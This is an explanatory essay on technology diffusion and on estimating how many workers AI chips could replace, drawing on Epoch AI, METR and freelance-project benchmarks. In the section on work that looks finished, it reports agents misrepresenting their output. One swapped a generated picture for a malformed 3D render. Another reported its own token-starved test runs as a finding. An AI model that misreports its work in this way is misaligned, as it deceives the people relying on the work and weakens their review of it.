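In a 1990 article, the economist Paul David compared the electric motor with the computer. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factory power around 1900, according to the essay *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, and David argued that an observer at the time could easily have concluded that electricity was a disappointment. He thought factories were slow to adopt electric motors mainly because the old plants still worked and it did not pay to scrap them. Growing industries that were building new plants benefited first.

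David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, dated the productivity gains from electric power to the 1920s. After three decades of slow growth, productivity in American manufacturing rose by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, as factories designed around electric power spread. The First World War, cheaper electricity from power companies and restrictions on immigration came at around the same time, so the timing alone can't prove that electricity was the cause.

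Skeptics argued that electrification and computers had little in common, and David defended the comparison in a later paper, *Understanding the Digital Economy's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. One difference that matters for forecasting is that the price of computing fell much faster than the price of electricity ever did. Delays caused by cost should therefore be shorter for computers than for electric motors, though delays caused by having to rebuild factories may not be.

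### Machine tools that stayed rare

In 1963 *Life* magazine photographed a programmable machine tool called the Milwaukee-Matic with the 18 workers it could replace. *Automation Anxiety*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports that factories had 180 of these machines. An official at one plant's union said that 60 percent of the members would lose their jobs without a shorter work week. By capacity arithmetic, 180 machines at 18 workers each could replace 3,240 people, about 0.02 percent of the 17 million Americans then working in factories.

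*Anatomy of Automation* (Baksy, Chandler and Lambert, University of Warwick, 2025) uses a commercial survey of the machines in British factories. The share of plants with computer-controlled machine tools rose from about 46 percent in 2004 to nearly 56 percent in 2023, some seventy years after engineers at MIT built the first numerically controlled tool. The share with industrial robots rose from about 4 percent in 2014 to 6 percent in 2023. Plants with robots employed more than 25 percent of the workers because robots are concentrated in large plants. Some plants may never need either machine, so nobody knows how close these shares are to their limits.

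Plants that bought computer-controlled tools for the first time had about 6 percent more employees over the next four years than plants in the same industry that did not. For robots the figure was about 8 percent. Adopters and non-adopters had been growing at similar rates beforehand, but a plant that expects more orders may both buy a machine and hire people, so the machine may not have caused the hiring. Restrepo warns that adoption can harm rivals, but Baksy and colleagues found that employment at competing plants rose too. American studies of robots have found job losses, so this result may not hold elsewhere. Plants that already had computer-controlled tools and bought more of them reduced the share of their staff in manufacturing jobs, which suggests that companies learn to replace workers some years after they first buy the machines.

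### Do newer technologies spread faster?

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) when each of 166 countries adopted each of 15 technologies over two centuries. On average a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag shrank over time, from more than a century for steamships to less than a decade for the internet.

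Some of that shrinkage comes from the data, which end in the early 2000s. A technology invented in 1990 could appear in them only if it had spread within about a dozen years, so slower ones of the same age are missing. The lag also measures when a technology arrived in a country, which can be long before it was widely used. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies but falling behind in how much they used them.

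Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, place four technologies on a common timeline that starts with each one's first usable product. They date electricity from the Niagara Falls power line in 1896, personal computers from 1977, the internet from 1995 and generative AI from the language model GPT-2 in 2019.

| Technology | What the figures count | Early reading | Later reading |
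|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Share of factory power from electric motors | 10% after 8 years | 78% after 33 years |
| Personal computer | Workers using a computer at work | 25% after 7 years | 46% after 16 years |
| Internet | Workers using it at work | 16% after 2 years | 42% after 6 years |
| Generative AI | Workers using it for their job | 33% after 5 years | 45% after 7 years |

By this measure, generative AI is spreading at about the speed of the internet and far faster than the personal computer. The choice of starting date doesn't favor generative AI or the PC by much. If adoption is counted instead from the product that became the standard, the IBM PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in 2022, then 25 percent of workers used a computer after three years and 45 percent used generative AI after three and a half.

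The rows measure different things. The figures for electric motors show how much of a factory's power they supplied, while the figures for generative AI count a worker who asks a chatbot one question a week as a user. Generative AI also runs on computers and networks that people already had, so it avoids the purchase that slowed the personal computer, but it still requires the redesign of work that slowed the electric motor.

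### Losses first, new jobs later

Esposito and Zhang also offer a reason why a new technology can look worse for jobs in its early years than it turns out to be. A software company that already has customers can use AI to answer support requests and need fewer people almost immediately. Someone who uses AI to start a company has to build a product, find customers and grow before hiring anyone, so the job losses appear in payroll statistics before the gains.

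One example offered is the spread of computers. American firms that started in 1978 or later employed 45.7 million people by 1998, or 42 percent of all payroll employees. Employment at firms that existed before 1978 fell by 5.7 million over the same twenty years. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because new firms start with no jobs and can only add them, so they would have gained on old firms even without computers.

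Comparing industries is a better test. By 1982, existing firms in industries more exposed to automation had clearly lost more jobs than those in less exposed industries. By 1998, new firms in the exposed industries appeared to have made up much of the difference, but the estimates were so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. The telephone evidence supports the idea more directly, since the new secretarial jobs appeared in other industries after the operators' jobs had disappeared.

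In one simulation, AI's use of computing becomes 50 percent more efficient and starting a project takes 25 percent less initial effort. If the efficiency gain arrives all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6 percent immediately and recover after about three years. If it spreads over seven years, paid hours never fall by more than about a quarter of a percent. In Levy Yeyati's model, the damage also depends heavily on speed. The recovery in the first simulation partly results from its assumptions, though. When people respond to higher incomes by working less, as some evidence suggests they do, hours can stay below their old level for fifteen years.

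A forecast based on capacity arithmetic can look right for a few years. If payrolls at established firms fall by about the predicted amount, the forecaster cannot tell from that figure alone whether new work will appear.

### What ended each delay

Farmers bought tractors as tractors improved and labor became more expensive. AT&T similarly automated telephone exchanges in small towns as cheaper and better switches made them worth converting. When cost is the main obstacle to adopting a machine, a forecaster who can predict prices and wages can predict adoption fairly well.

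A low price would not have helped AT&T in 1905, because the automatic switch did not fit the rest of its business. A delay of this sort can last for decades and then end quickly. Once AT&T had a working procedure for converting an exchange, it could repeat the steps elsewhere, and the share of its telephones with dials rose from zero to 32 percent in eleven years.

Factory owners kept using buildings they had already paid for, as firms do with old machines, and this delay ended as growing industries built new plants. The need to redesign the building also led owners to keep the old one longer, so the causes of delay overlap.

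### Technologies that spread quickly

Hybrid corn went from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual use in 4 to 12 years, depending on the state. Farmers buy seed every year and could plant the new seed with the machines they had, so they didn't have to wait for old equipment to wear out. Vaccines and antibiotics also spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century, and doctors could prescribe them without reorganizing their practices. Feigenbaum and Gross use these examples to distinguish technologies that fit into existing work from those that require the work around them to change. They put fraud detection by AI in the first group.

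Some forecasts have also been far too low. Throughout the 2010s the International Energy Agency published scenarios in which annual solar installations stayed about level or rose only slightly. Actual installations rose from under 20 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 400 in 2023. The agency said its scenarios showed the results of existing or announced policies and were not predictions, but many governments and companies used them as forecasts. The scenarios did not account for a feedback loop in which higher production made panels cheaper, which brought in more buyers.

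The same loop could make AI spread faster than older machines did. Someone who had corrected for the usual optimism about new technology would have underestimated solar by a factor of twenty. That error was about N, the number of machines, which exceeded every official scenario. But solar panels stand idle at night, so a gigawatt of panels produces much less electricity in a year than a gigawatt of coal plants can. In 2024 solar provided about 7 percent of the world's electricity, and coal plants generated more than ever before because demand had grown too.

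### Which cases historians study

Economists study the telephone switch and the electric motor partly because they were adopted slowly. A technology that replaced workers in five years without trouble is less puzzling, so fewer people write about it. A forecaster who bases the typical lag on the famous cases will probably overestimate it.

The surveys of 21 and 265 innovations are less open to this problem, and their 15 to 30 years are a better starting point than AT&T's decades. But they are biased in the other direction, because they include only inventions that eventually reached 90 percent of their users and leave out machines that never caught on. Their figures estimate the lag for a new technology only if it succeeds.

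The length of the transition also depends on the starting date. AT&T's took 89 years counting from Strowger's invention, and 61 counting from 1917, when its engineers decided that the switch was good enough for big cities. For an operator in Lawrence, the time that mattered was the two or three years between the decision to convert her exchange and the night the company cut the wires.

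## Counting AI workers from computing capacity

For office work, forecasters use the same formula but count computer chips instead of robots or cars. N is the number of chips, q is the number of tokens a chip produces per productive hour, u is the share of its time or capacity in use, and h is the number of tokens that equal one person's work. For Hunt and Hunt's robots, q and h cancelled. Human work isn't measured in tokens, so a forecaster has to decide how many tokens equal a day of it, and the result depends heavily on that decision.

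### Seven million digital workers

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy on tasks its GPT-5 model could already do. The estimate started from press reports implying that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100s, the chip used as the standard unit. About 44 percent of that, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, ran models for users. The rest trained new models or ran experiments.

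Those 480,000 chips could perform about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs between 100 and 600 billion operations to produce one token, so the chips could produce between 17 and 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch AI also estimated usage. ChatGPT's users sent roughly 4 billion messages a day, or 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens per message. Software that calls OpenAI's models directly might add a quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

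Epoch AI converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first was based on human thinking speed, which is about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second used data from METR, a group that gives people and AI systems the same software tasks. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for eight hours of such work.

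| Tokens that equal one working day | Where the figure comes from | Digital workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | Speed of human thought | 80 million |
| 800,000 | GPT-5 on software tasks, low end | 24 million |
| 8 million | GPT-5 on software tasks, high end | 2.4 million |

The combined median was 7 million, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The exchange rate between tokens and working days contributes most to that width. In the table, changing it alone changes the answer 33-fold, while the estimates of daily tokens differ tenfold, from 10 to 100 trillion after rounding. The token estimates can also be roughly checked against message counts, but there is no such check on how many tokens equal a working day. There may not be one correct rate, because GPT-5 can translate a page with far fewer tokens than a person would think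 while doing it, but can use many more than a person on hard debugging.

Epoch AI did not treat the 7 million digital workers as lost jobs because AI could not yet do everything people do. The chips were also already in use. The 20 trillion tokens in the usage check went to people asking ChatGPT about recipes and homework as well as about work. To run 7 million digital workers, OpenAI would have had to take most of its chips away from its users.

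### Busy chips at 12 percent utilization

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, one H100 can perform 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second. At that speed, 480,000 of them would perform 8.2 × 10²⁵ operations a day. The estimate of 10²⁵ therefore implies about 12 percent utilization, which is within the 5 to 30 percent range that Epoch AI assumed.

A chip can run at 12 percent utilization even when it has enough customers. To produce each token, it has to read the model's parameters and the earlier text from memory, and its arithmetic units spend much of that time waiting. Epoch AI fitted a model of this process to 111 test runs in 2026 and found that chips reached about 65 percent of their rated speed when arithmetic was the limit, and about 30 percent of their rated memory speed when memory was. Better software can reduce the waiting, whereas a robotaxi company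 with empty cars needs more passengers.

Chips can also sit idle when there are too few requests, since most people send them during the day. A forecaster who multiplies by a single u can easily account for one of these losses and forget the other.

### Counting by brains

Another method divides computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day, and OpenAI's 10²⁵ a day would amount to about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and puts its own estimate about 500 times higher, but its figure of seven million is only 70 times as large, and its figure of 80 million, based on thinking speed, is 800 times as large.

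The brain method also compares a chip's whole day with a brain's whole day, although people work only eight hours a day. Counting only those hours triples the result to about 350,000. Most of the remaining gap comes from the assumption that a computer needs as many operations as a brain to do the same work. At 240,000 tokens a day, GPT-5 would use between 200 and 1,200 times fewer operations than a brain does in eight hours. Epoch AI acknowledges that the brain figure is uncertain, so a large disagreement between the methods is not surprising.

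### The same sum as a case for slowness

In the early 1980s, capacity arithmetic mostly produced alarming forecasts. Some forecasters have applied it to AI chips to argue that there is less cause for alarm. Milkweed estimated in *Compute as People* that the world's AI chips could replace only about 1 percent of knowledge workers, even if AI could do every white-collar task.

Milkweed estimated the number of digital workers from prices. In METR's study, about $80 of AI use did work that took people 13 hours, or roughly $6 per hour of expert labor. Amazon charged twice that to rent an H100 for an hour, so Milkweed counted each chip as two experts. The world had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, which gave 8 million digital workers, compared with 1 billion knowledge workers. At half of Amazon's rental price, the same method would count each chip as one expert, and the total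 would fall to 4 million.

A third estimate, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (March 2026), reached almost the same number by a different method. It counted 6 million AI chips in the world and assigned 60 percent of them to running models. An eight-chip server can produce about 3,000 tokens a second at its peak. The estimate halved that to leave room for busy periods and assumed that a digital worker needs 100 tokens a second, so each server supports 15 of them. The total is 6.8 million digital workers, equal to 0.7 percent of the number of knowledge workers.

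As a check on this figure, an estimate based on revenue gave about 8 million AI workers, and one based on electricity gave about 15 million. Revenue is a weak check because it measures what customers already spend on AI, including chatbots, not what the chips could do.

Both calculations count the workers on duty at a single moment, but chips, like robots, can also run during the other two shifts. The table puts the estimates on the same basis.

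| Estimate | Chips running models | Digital workers | Workers per chip | Workers per chip over three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 480,000 | 7 million | 15 | 15 (already counts the whole day) |
| Milkweed | 4 million | 8 million | 2 | 6 |
| 01.me | 3.6 million | 6.8 million | 1.9 | 6 |

If every chip is assumed to run around the clock, the forecasters' estimates of how much work a chip can do agree within a factor of three. Their totals are close because Epoch AI counted one company's chips, while the others counted the world's and assumed each did less work. Whether a forecast makes automation sound fast or slow depends mostly on the comparison its author chooses. For example, seven million AI workers is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer but less than 1 percent of all knowledge workers.

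The slow forecasts also rise quickly for later years. Milkweed expected the cost of running AI to fall at least tenfold a year, so the same calculation that gave 1 percent for 2025 gave 100 percent for 2027. The 01.me post projected 1.4 billion digital workers by 2030.

It also allowed for large differences in output between tasks. For code or documents, in software that AI can use easily, the author thought a digital worker could produce 10 to 100 times as much as a person without AI, which would turn 6.8 million into 68 to 680 million. An agent that has to click through an old program's menus takes 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary and may be slower than a person. A single q for all office work therefore hides more variation than a single q for welding robots.

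### How chips differ from cars and robots

A company that wants a second robot has to buy one. A lab that has trained a model can run more copies of it on any suitable chips without paying for the training again. Epoch AI describes the consequence with a simple formula:

output = k × I × Tᶜ

The formula for output is k × I × T^c, where I is the computing power that runs the model, T is the computing power that went into training it, k is a constant, and c is probably around 1. Doubling I doubles output, just as doubling the number of robots would. If T also doubles and c is 1, output quadruples, because a better-trained model gets more work out of each chip. Epoch AI expects this to hold only over a limited range, perhaps a few factors of ten. The formula also leaves out the fall in prices that so much extra output would cause.

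Each copy of a frontier model still typically occupies a few dozen chips, but many users share it. Epoch AI calculated that, on short requests, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips gets the most out of its hardware when it serves about 870 users at once.

Software can also raise the output of chips that are already installed. Milkweed notes that the cost of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 fell from roughly $40 to 10 cents in less than two years, a 400-fold drop. Factory robots from 1983 did not become hundreds of times more productive after installation. But labs may not pass such savings on. 01.me expects the savings to go mostly into more capable models until about 2028, which would keep the cost of a digital worker roughly level.

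Chips can switch tasks in seconds, for example from reviewing contracts to writing code, while a welding robot needs new tools and a new program to do a different job. When customer demand drops at night, a lab can use the same chips for research. Because this keeps the chips busy, a high utilization rate is poor evidence that they are replacing workers.

One model can also serve every occupation that works at a computer, as far as its abilities allow, so the 1 percent figure is less reassuring than it looks. Spread evenly across knowledge work, 7 million digital workers would equal 0.7 percent of the world's knowledge workers. If their owners used them all for software, they would equal 23 percent of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers. Epoch AI considers a more extreme case, in which labs use digital workers mainly for AI research. The frontier labs employ only about 10,000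 people, so even 1 percent of the digital workers, or 70,000, would outnumber them.

### The inputs in late 2026

OpenAI's chip count has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. About half of these, or 870,000, ran models for users. If nothing else in the calculation changed, using this figure would raise the estimated number of digital workers from 7 million to almost 13 million.

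OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. Outside forecasts cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) imply that its computing power will grow about fourfold over the year, to around 7 million H100-equivalents. If half of that capacity runs models, the same calculation gives about 50 million digital workers.

Half may be too high an estimate of the share of chips that serve customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and that less than a third of it went to serving customers. If OpenAI used a third of its chips to serve customers, the 50 million would fall to about 34 million.

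The gap between machines built and machines deployed also appears worldwide. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running, because data centers need months to install them. Announced spending is an even weaker guide to N. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). But in *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found $213.8 billion of arrangements in Anthropic's filings that either depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals or can end early. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that sum by the end of September 2027.

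Token counts have grown at a similar pace. Google's models processed 7 billion tokens a minute for outside developers and companies in the third quarter of 2025 and nearly 32 billion a minute one year later, according to quarterly figures collected in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

These totals can't go straight into the formula. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second in early 2026, or some 440 trillion a day. Dividing by 240,000 tokens per worker gives 1.8 billion digital workers, nearly twice the number of human knowledge workers, and the economy showed no sign of so much added labor. Most of the tokens were probably text that models read rather than wrote. If models read eight tokens for each one they write, they wrote about 49 trillion a day, which equals the work of 6 to 61 million workers at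 GPT-5's rate on software tasks. Many of those tokens were answers to search queries, which didn't replace any workers.

How much an agent reads also changes how much the chips can produce. In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated how many tokens the Blackwell chips that existed at the end of 2025 could write if they ran Kimi K2.6, an open model. Those chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at that time. Kimi K2.6 is about as capable as GPT-5, so GPT-5's token use is a reasonable basis for converting the results into workers.

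| Tokens the model reads for every 1,000 it writes | World output, tokens per second | Digital workers, at 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (typical request) | 20 billion | 216 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 (typical coding agent) | 6 billion | 65 to 650 million |
| 128,000 (long coding session) | 500 million | 5 to 54 million |

These are capacity ceilings, which assume that every Blackwell chip runs this one model and none is used for training. The chips could do the work of anywhere from half a percent of the world's knowledge workers to more than twice as many as exist. An agent that has to keep a large set of documents or a big program in context falls near the bottom of the table, so the ceiling is lowest for the long, involved work people usually mean when they talk about replacing an employee.

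Between 2025 and May 2026, the best model became more expensive per token, while the abilities of 2025's best model became 60 percent cheaper. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of an engineer's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. By May 2026 OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 cost $30 per million tokens written, three times the price in that estimate, so a task that used as many tokens would cost $3 to $30. Kimi K2.6, whose abilities were comparable to GPT-5's, cost $4 per million, so the same task would cost 40 cents to $4.

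### Whether the shortage of chips limits replacement

AI companies had trouble getting enough chips for most of 2026. In May, Epoch AI calculated that the supply of tokens was growing 3.4-fold a year and estimated that demand was growing about tenfold. Hourly rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30 percent that year. Anthropic reduced what its customers could use at peak hours. In June, Google limited Meta's use of Gemini because it lacked capacity, and Meta told its staff to conserve tokens (Constantin 2026, *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*). In the autumn, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* described small resellers of computing power that were struggling to find any.

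The estimate of tenfold growth in demand is uncertain because it rests on total traffic at Google and across the industry, which includes free search summaries. Google's traffic from developers and companies grew 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter, much closer to the growth in supply. But traffic understates demand during a shortage, because providers can't serve more tokens than their chips produce.

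The chip rental market loosened in late November. SpaceX, which rents out chips in its data centers, cut the price of small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, and Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older chips, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that some startups were quietly subletting theirs.

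It is too early to call this a glut. The 50,000 chips equal about 4 percent of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Rents for one common Blackwell chip were still 48 percent higher than in late August, although Anthropic's token prices had fallen by 49 percent over the same months. But JPMorgan estimated in June that chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

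A shortage of chips doesn't by itself mean that chips are holding back the replacement of workers. By Milkweed's estimate, an H100 does two hours of expert work in an hour. METR valued an hour of a software engineer's time at about $144, so that work would be worth $287. Even before the price cuts, small customers paid SpaceX at most $15.50 an hour to rent a Blackwell chip, which is more powerful than an H100. If buyers could easily turn an hour on a chip into two hours of expert labor, they would have bid far more when chips were scarce.

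The comparison is rough because long contracts hold some rents down and the companies between the chip and the final customer take a share of the value. 01.me estimates that a digital worker whose hardware and power cost $125 a month sells for about $2,950 after those companies add their margins. Even that price is only about $18 an hour for a 160-hour month, far below what an expert earns.

The most likely explanation is that the least valuable uses of chips rented in 2026 were worth much less than an expert's wage, either because agents could not do the expert's job or because employers were not ready to hand it over. In that case, the chip shortage limited AI use in general, but computing capacity was not yet the limit on replacing experts. If it becomes the limit, chip rents should rise toward the wages of the people whose work the chips can do.

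## Tests of AI agents on real work

A forecaster who converts tokens into worker-equivalents has to know how often an AI agent does a job well enough that nobody has to redo it. Chip rents are only indirect evidence of this. Since 2025, researchers have tested agents directly on work that clients had already paid people to do.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including game development, architecture, audio editing and data analysis. Each comes with a brief, the files the freelancer worked from and the finished product. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

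An agent receives the brief and the files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators agreed with each other about 94 percent of the time.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed six projects, or 2.5 percent of the total. Those six were cheaper than average and made up 1.2 percent of the combined cost of all the projects. Across the agents tested, evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the deliverables, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupted files in 18 percent. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

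By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had produced usable results on 15.8 percent of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, or 99 projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives about 21 percent each for the company's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so an employer who chose either would get about half as many usable results as with Fable 5.2.

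The Center for AI Safety found that agents succeeded as often, or slightly more often, on projects that took a freelancer longer. Agents could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but finished some coding jobs in minutes that would have taken a person hours. This is another reason no single number of tokens equals a working day.

The projects are easier to hand over than most office work. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve talking with the client or working in a team, and work that evaluators could not easily judge on a screen, such as back-end programming. The freelancer who had done each job also supplied the brief, so it contained everything needed to finish. In an ordinary job, part of the work is finding out what the client wants. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this index and two similar tests in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and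 concluded that even high scores would not imply that AI could do a whole profession.

### What a failure costs

An agent that succeeds on 80 percent of tasks does not replace 80 percent of the labor, because nobody knows in advance which tasks will fail. Someone has to check the results and repair the bad ones. The labor left per task is

labor left = c + (1 − p) × r

where p is the share of tasks the agent gets right, c is the time to check one result and r is the time to repair one failure. Both times are fractions of what a person would need to do the task alone.

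Suppose an AI agent succeeds on 80 percent of its tasks, checking each result takes a quarter of the time a person would need to do the task, and a person has to redo each failed task from the start. The human labor left is 0.25 + 0.20, or 45 percent of the original. A company with 100 people doing this work would still need 45 of them, so the agent would replace 55 workers. Counting every task the agent attempted would give an estimate of 100, and counting only its successes would give 80.

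| Tasks the agent gets right | Hours of human work left out of 100 | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| 15.8% | 109 | −9 |
| 41.3% | 84 | 16 |
| 80% | 45 | 55 |
| 95% | 30 | 70 |
| 99% | 26 | 74 |

With these costs, an agent that gets fewer than a quarter of its tasks right wastes more time than it saves. When it gets more than 95 percent right, nearly all the remaining labor is checking, so greater reliability saves little unless the company also checks less.

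Whether it can afford to check less depends on what a mistake costs. If a failure that nobody catches does damage worth L times the labor of the task, checking every result pays when

L > r + c/(1 − p)

Checking is worthwhile at 80 percent success if L, the loss from an undetected fault, exceeds 2.25 hours of labor, but at 99 percent L must exceed 26 hours. As agents became more reliable, a company would therefore stop checking routine product descriptions long before it stopped checking structural drawings. If it checked one result in ten at 99 percent reliability, the labor left per 100 results would fall from 26 hours to about 2.6, but almost 1 percent of results would have undetected faults.

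The freelance projects give a rough lower bound for c. Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average, about 2 percent of the time the median project took. At that rate, an agent with 41.3 percent success would save 39 hours out of 100 instead of 16. This is a lower bound because the evaluators could compare the work with a professional's finished version and only had to accept or reject it, while a client has no such version and needs a list of what to fix.

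### Work that looks finished

Checking AI agents' work would cost less if AI could do it reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its freelance projects and tuned it until it matched people's verdicts on the work of older models. The judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 percent. At least 65 percent of the projects it approved were therefore ones that people had rejected.

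The judge did poorly because checking the work required the same skills that the agents lacked, such as opening a 3D model in professional software and inspecting it. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a render of its 3D model, which was malformed. Anyone can spot a corrupted file in seconds, but detecting this substitution required opening the 3D model. Checking may therefore take longer as agents improve, because the crude failures disappear first.

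In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI agents on the work of Epoch AI's own staff and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but a supervisor would still have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and it reported the missing answers as a finding about the models. To catch this error, a reviewer has to understand the experiment about as well as the person who would otherwise have run it.

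Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and none met the employee standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). One simple chart-making task had already been dropped from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work, and began doing so soon after the success rate became high enough.

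### Trials with programmers

Benchmarks like these leave the agent to work alone, but most people use AI as a helper. METR, whose software tasks Epoch AI used for its token estimate, ran a trial in early 2025 to measure how much AI helps. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The tools in the trial are now nearly two years old.

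METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the 47 newcomers took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). Neither result rules out no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

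A trial can underestimate the time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks where it helps most. For example, a programmer might have ten tasks of ten hours each, with AI saving 10 percent of the time on eight of them and 90 percent on the other two. The true saving is 26 percent, but if the programmer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure 10 percent.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, supports the idea that the gains are uneven. It estimated a time saving of 6 percent overall, 12 percent on tasks where programmers had expected AI to help a lot, and 25 percent for the programmer who gained most. It cannot account for tasks that the programmers never submitted.

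METR has since tried a design that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The comparison shows how much the newer model adds, but it can't show how much labor either model saves because no group worked without AI.

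Time saved also differs from value added. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked about both. Its report gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard. The measured speed-up is large because the dashboard would have taken a long time to build by hand, but without AI the researcher might never have built it. Capacity arithmetic counts the tokens used to build it as replaced labor, although no worker has lost work.

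### More code, about as much software

Even a perfect trial would not show what a company does with the time its programmers save. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared companies that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted late or not at all. They used records from 718 companies, covering about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026.

After companies adopted AI agents, their programmers added 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more batches of changes for review. The number of finished tasks, which programmers mark as resolved once the code is in use, did not clearly increase. Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. The tasks had not become noticeably larger either, so a shift to bigger projects does not explain the lack of a clear increase.

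Code review held back the rest, because reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and they sent back a larger share of the changes. For example, if a team writes 100 changes a week and can review 110, and agents raise the number written to 130, the team finishes at most 110. It finishes fewer if more changes need a second review. A 30 percent increase in changes written therefore raises the team's output by at most 10 percent.

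In the checking formula, c had become the limit on what a team could finish. The evidence is weaker than a randomized trial's because companies chose when to adopt the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on how long security and legal approval took, which should have little to do with how fast a company was growing. The data are also averages over whole companies, including programmers who rarely used the tools.

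This study comes closest to testing how much labor machine output replaces, and it found no significant change in employment. But neither the trials nor the company records include a firm that tried to do without programmers to review the code.

### Which tasks were worth automating

An agent also has to be cheaper than the person it replaces. Earlier studies had counted the tasks that AI could technically do. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) made the first careful count of the tasks that AI could do for less than a worker. For each task that depends on seeing, such as inspecting products, the paper estimated the cost of building and running a computer vision system accurate enough to do it. At the costs of the time, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23 percent of the wages paid for vision tasks.

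"Beyond AI Exposure" gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6 percent of the time checking ingredients. A camera system that took over all the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. The paper estimates that even if costs fell by 20 percent a year, it would take decades for automating most such tasks to become worthwhile.

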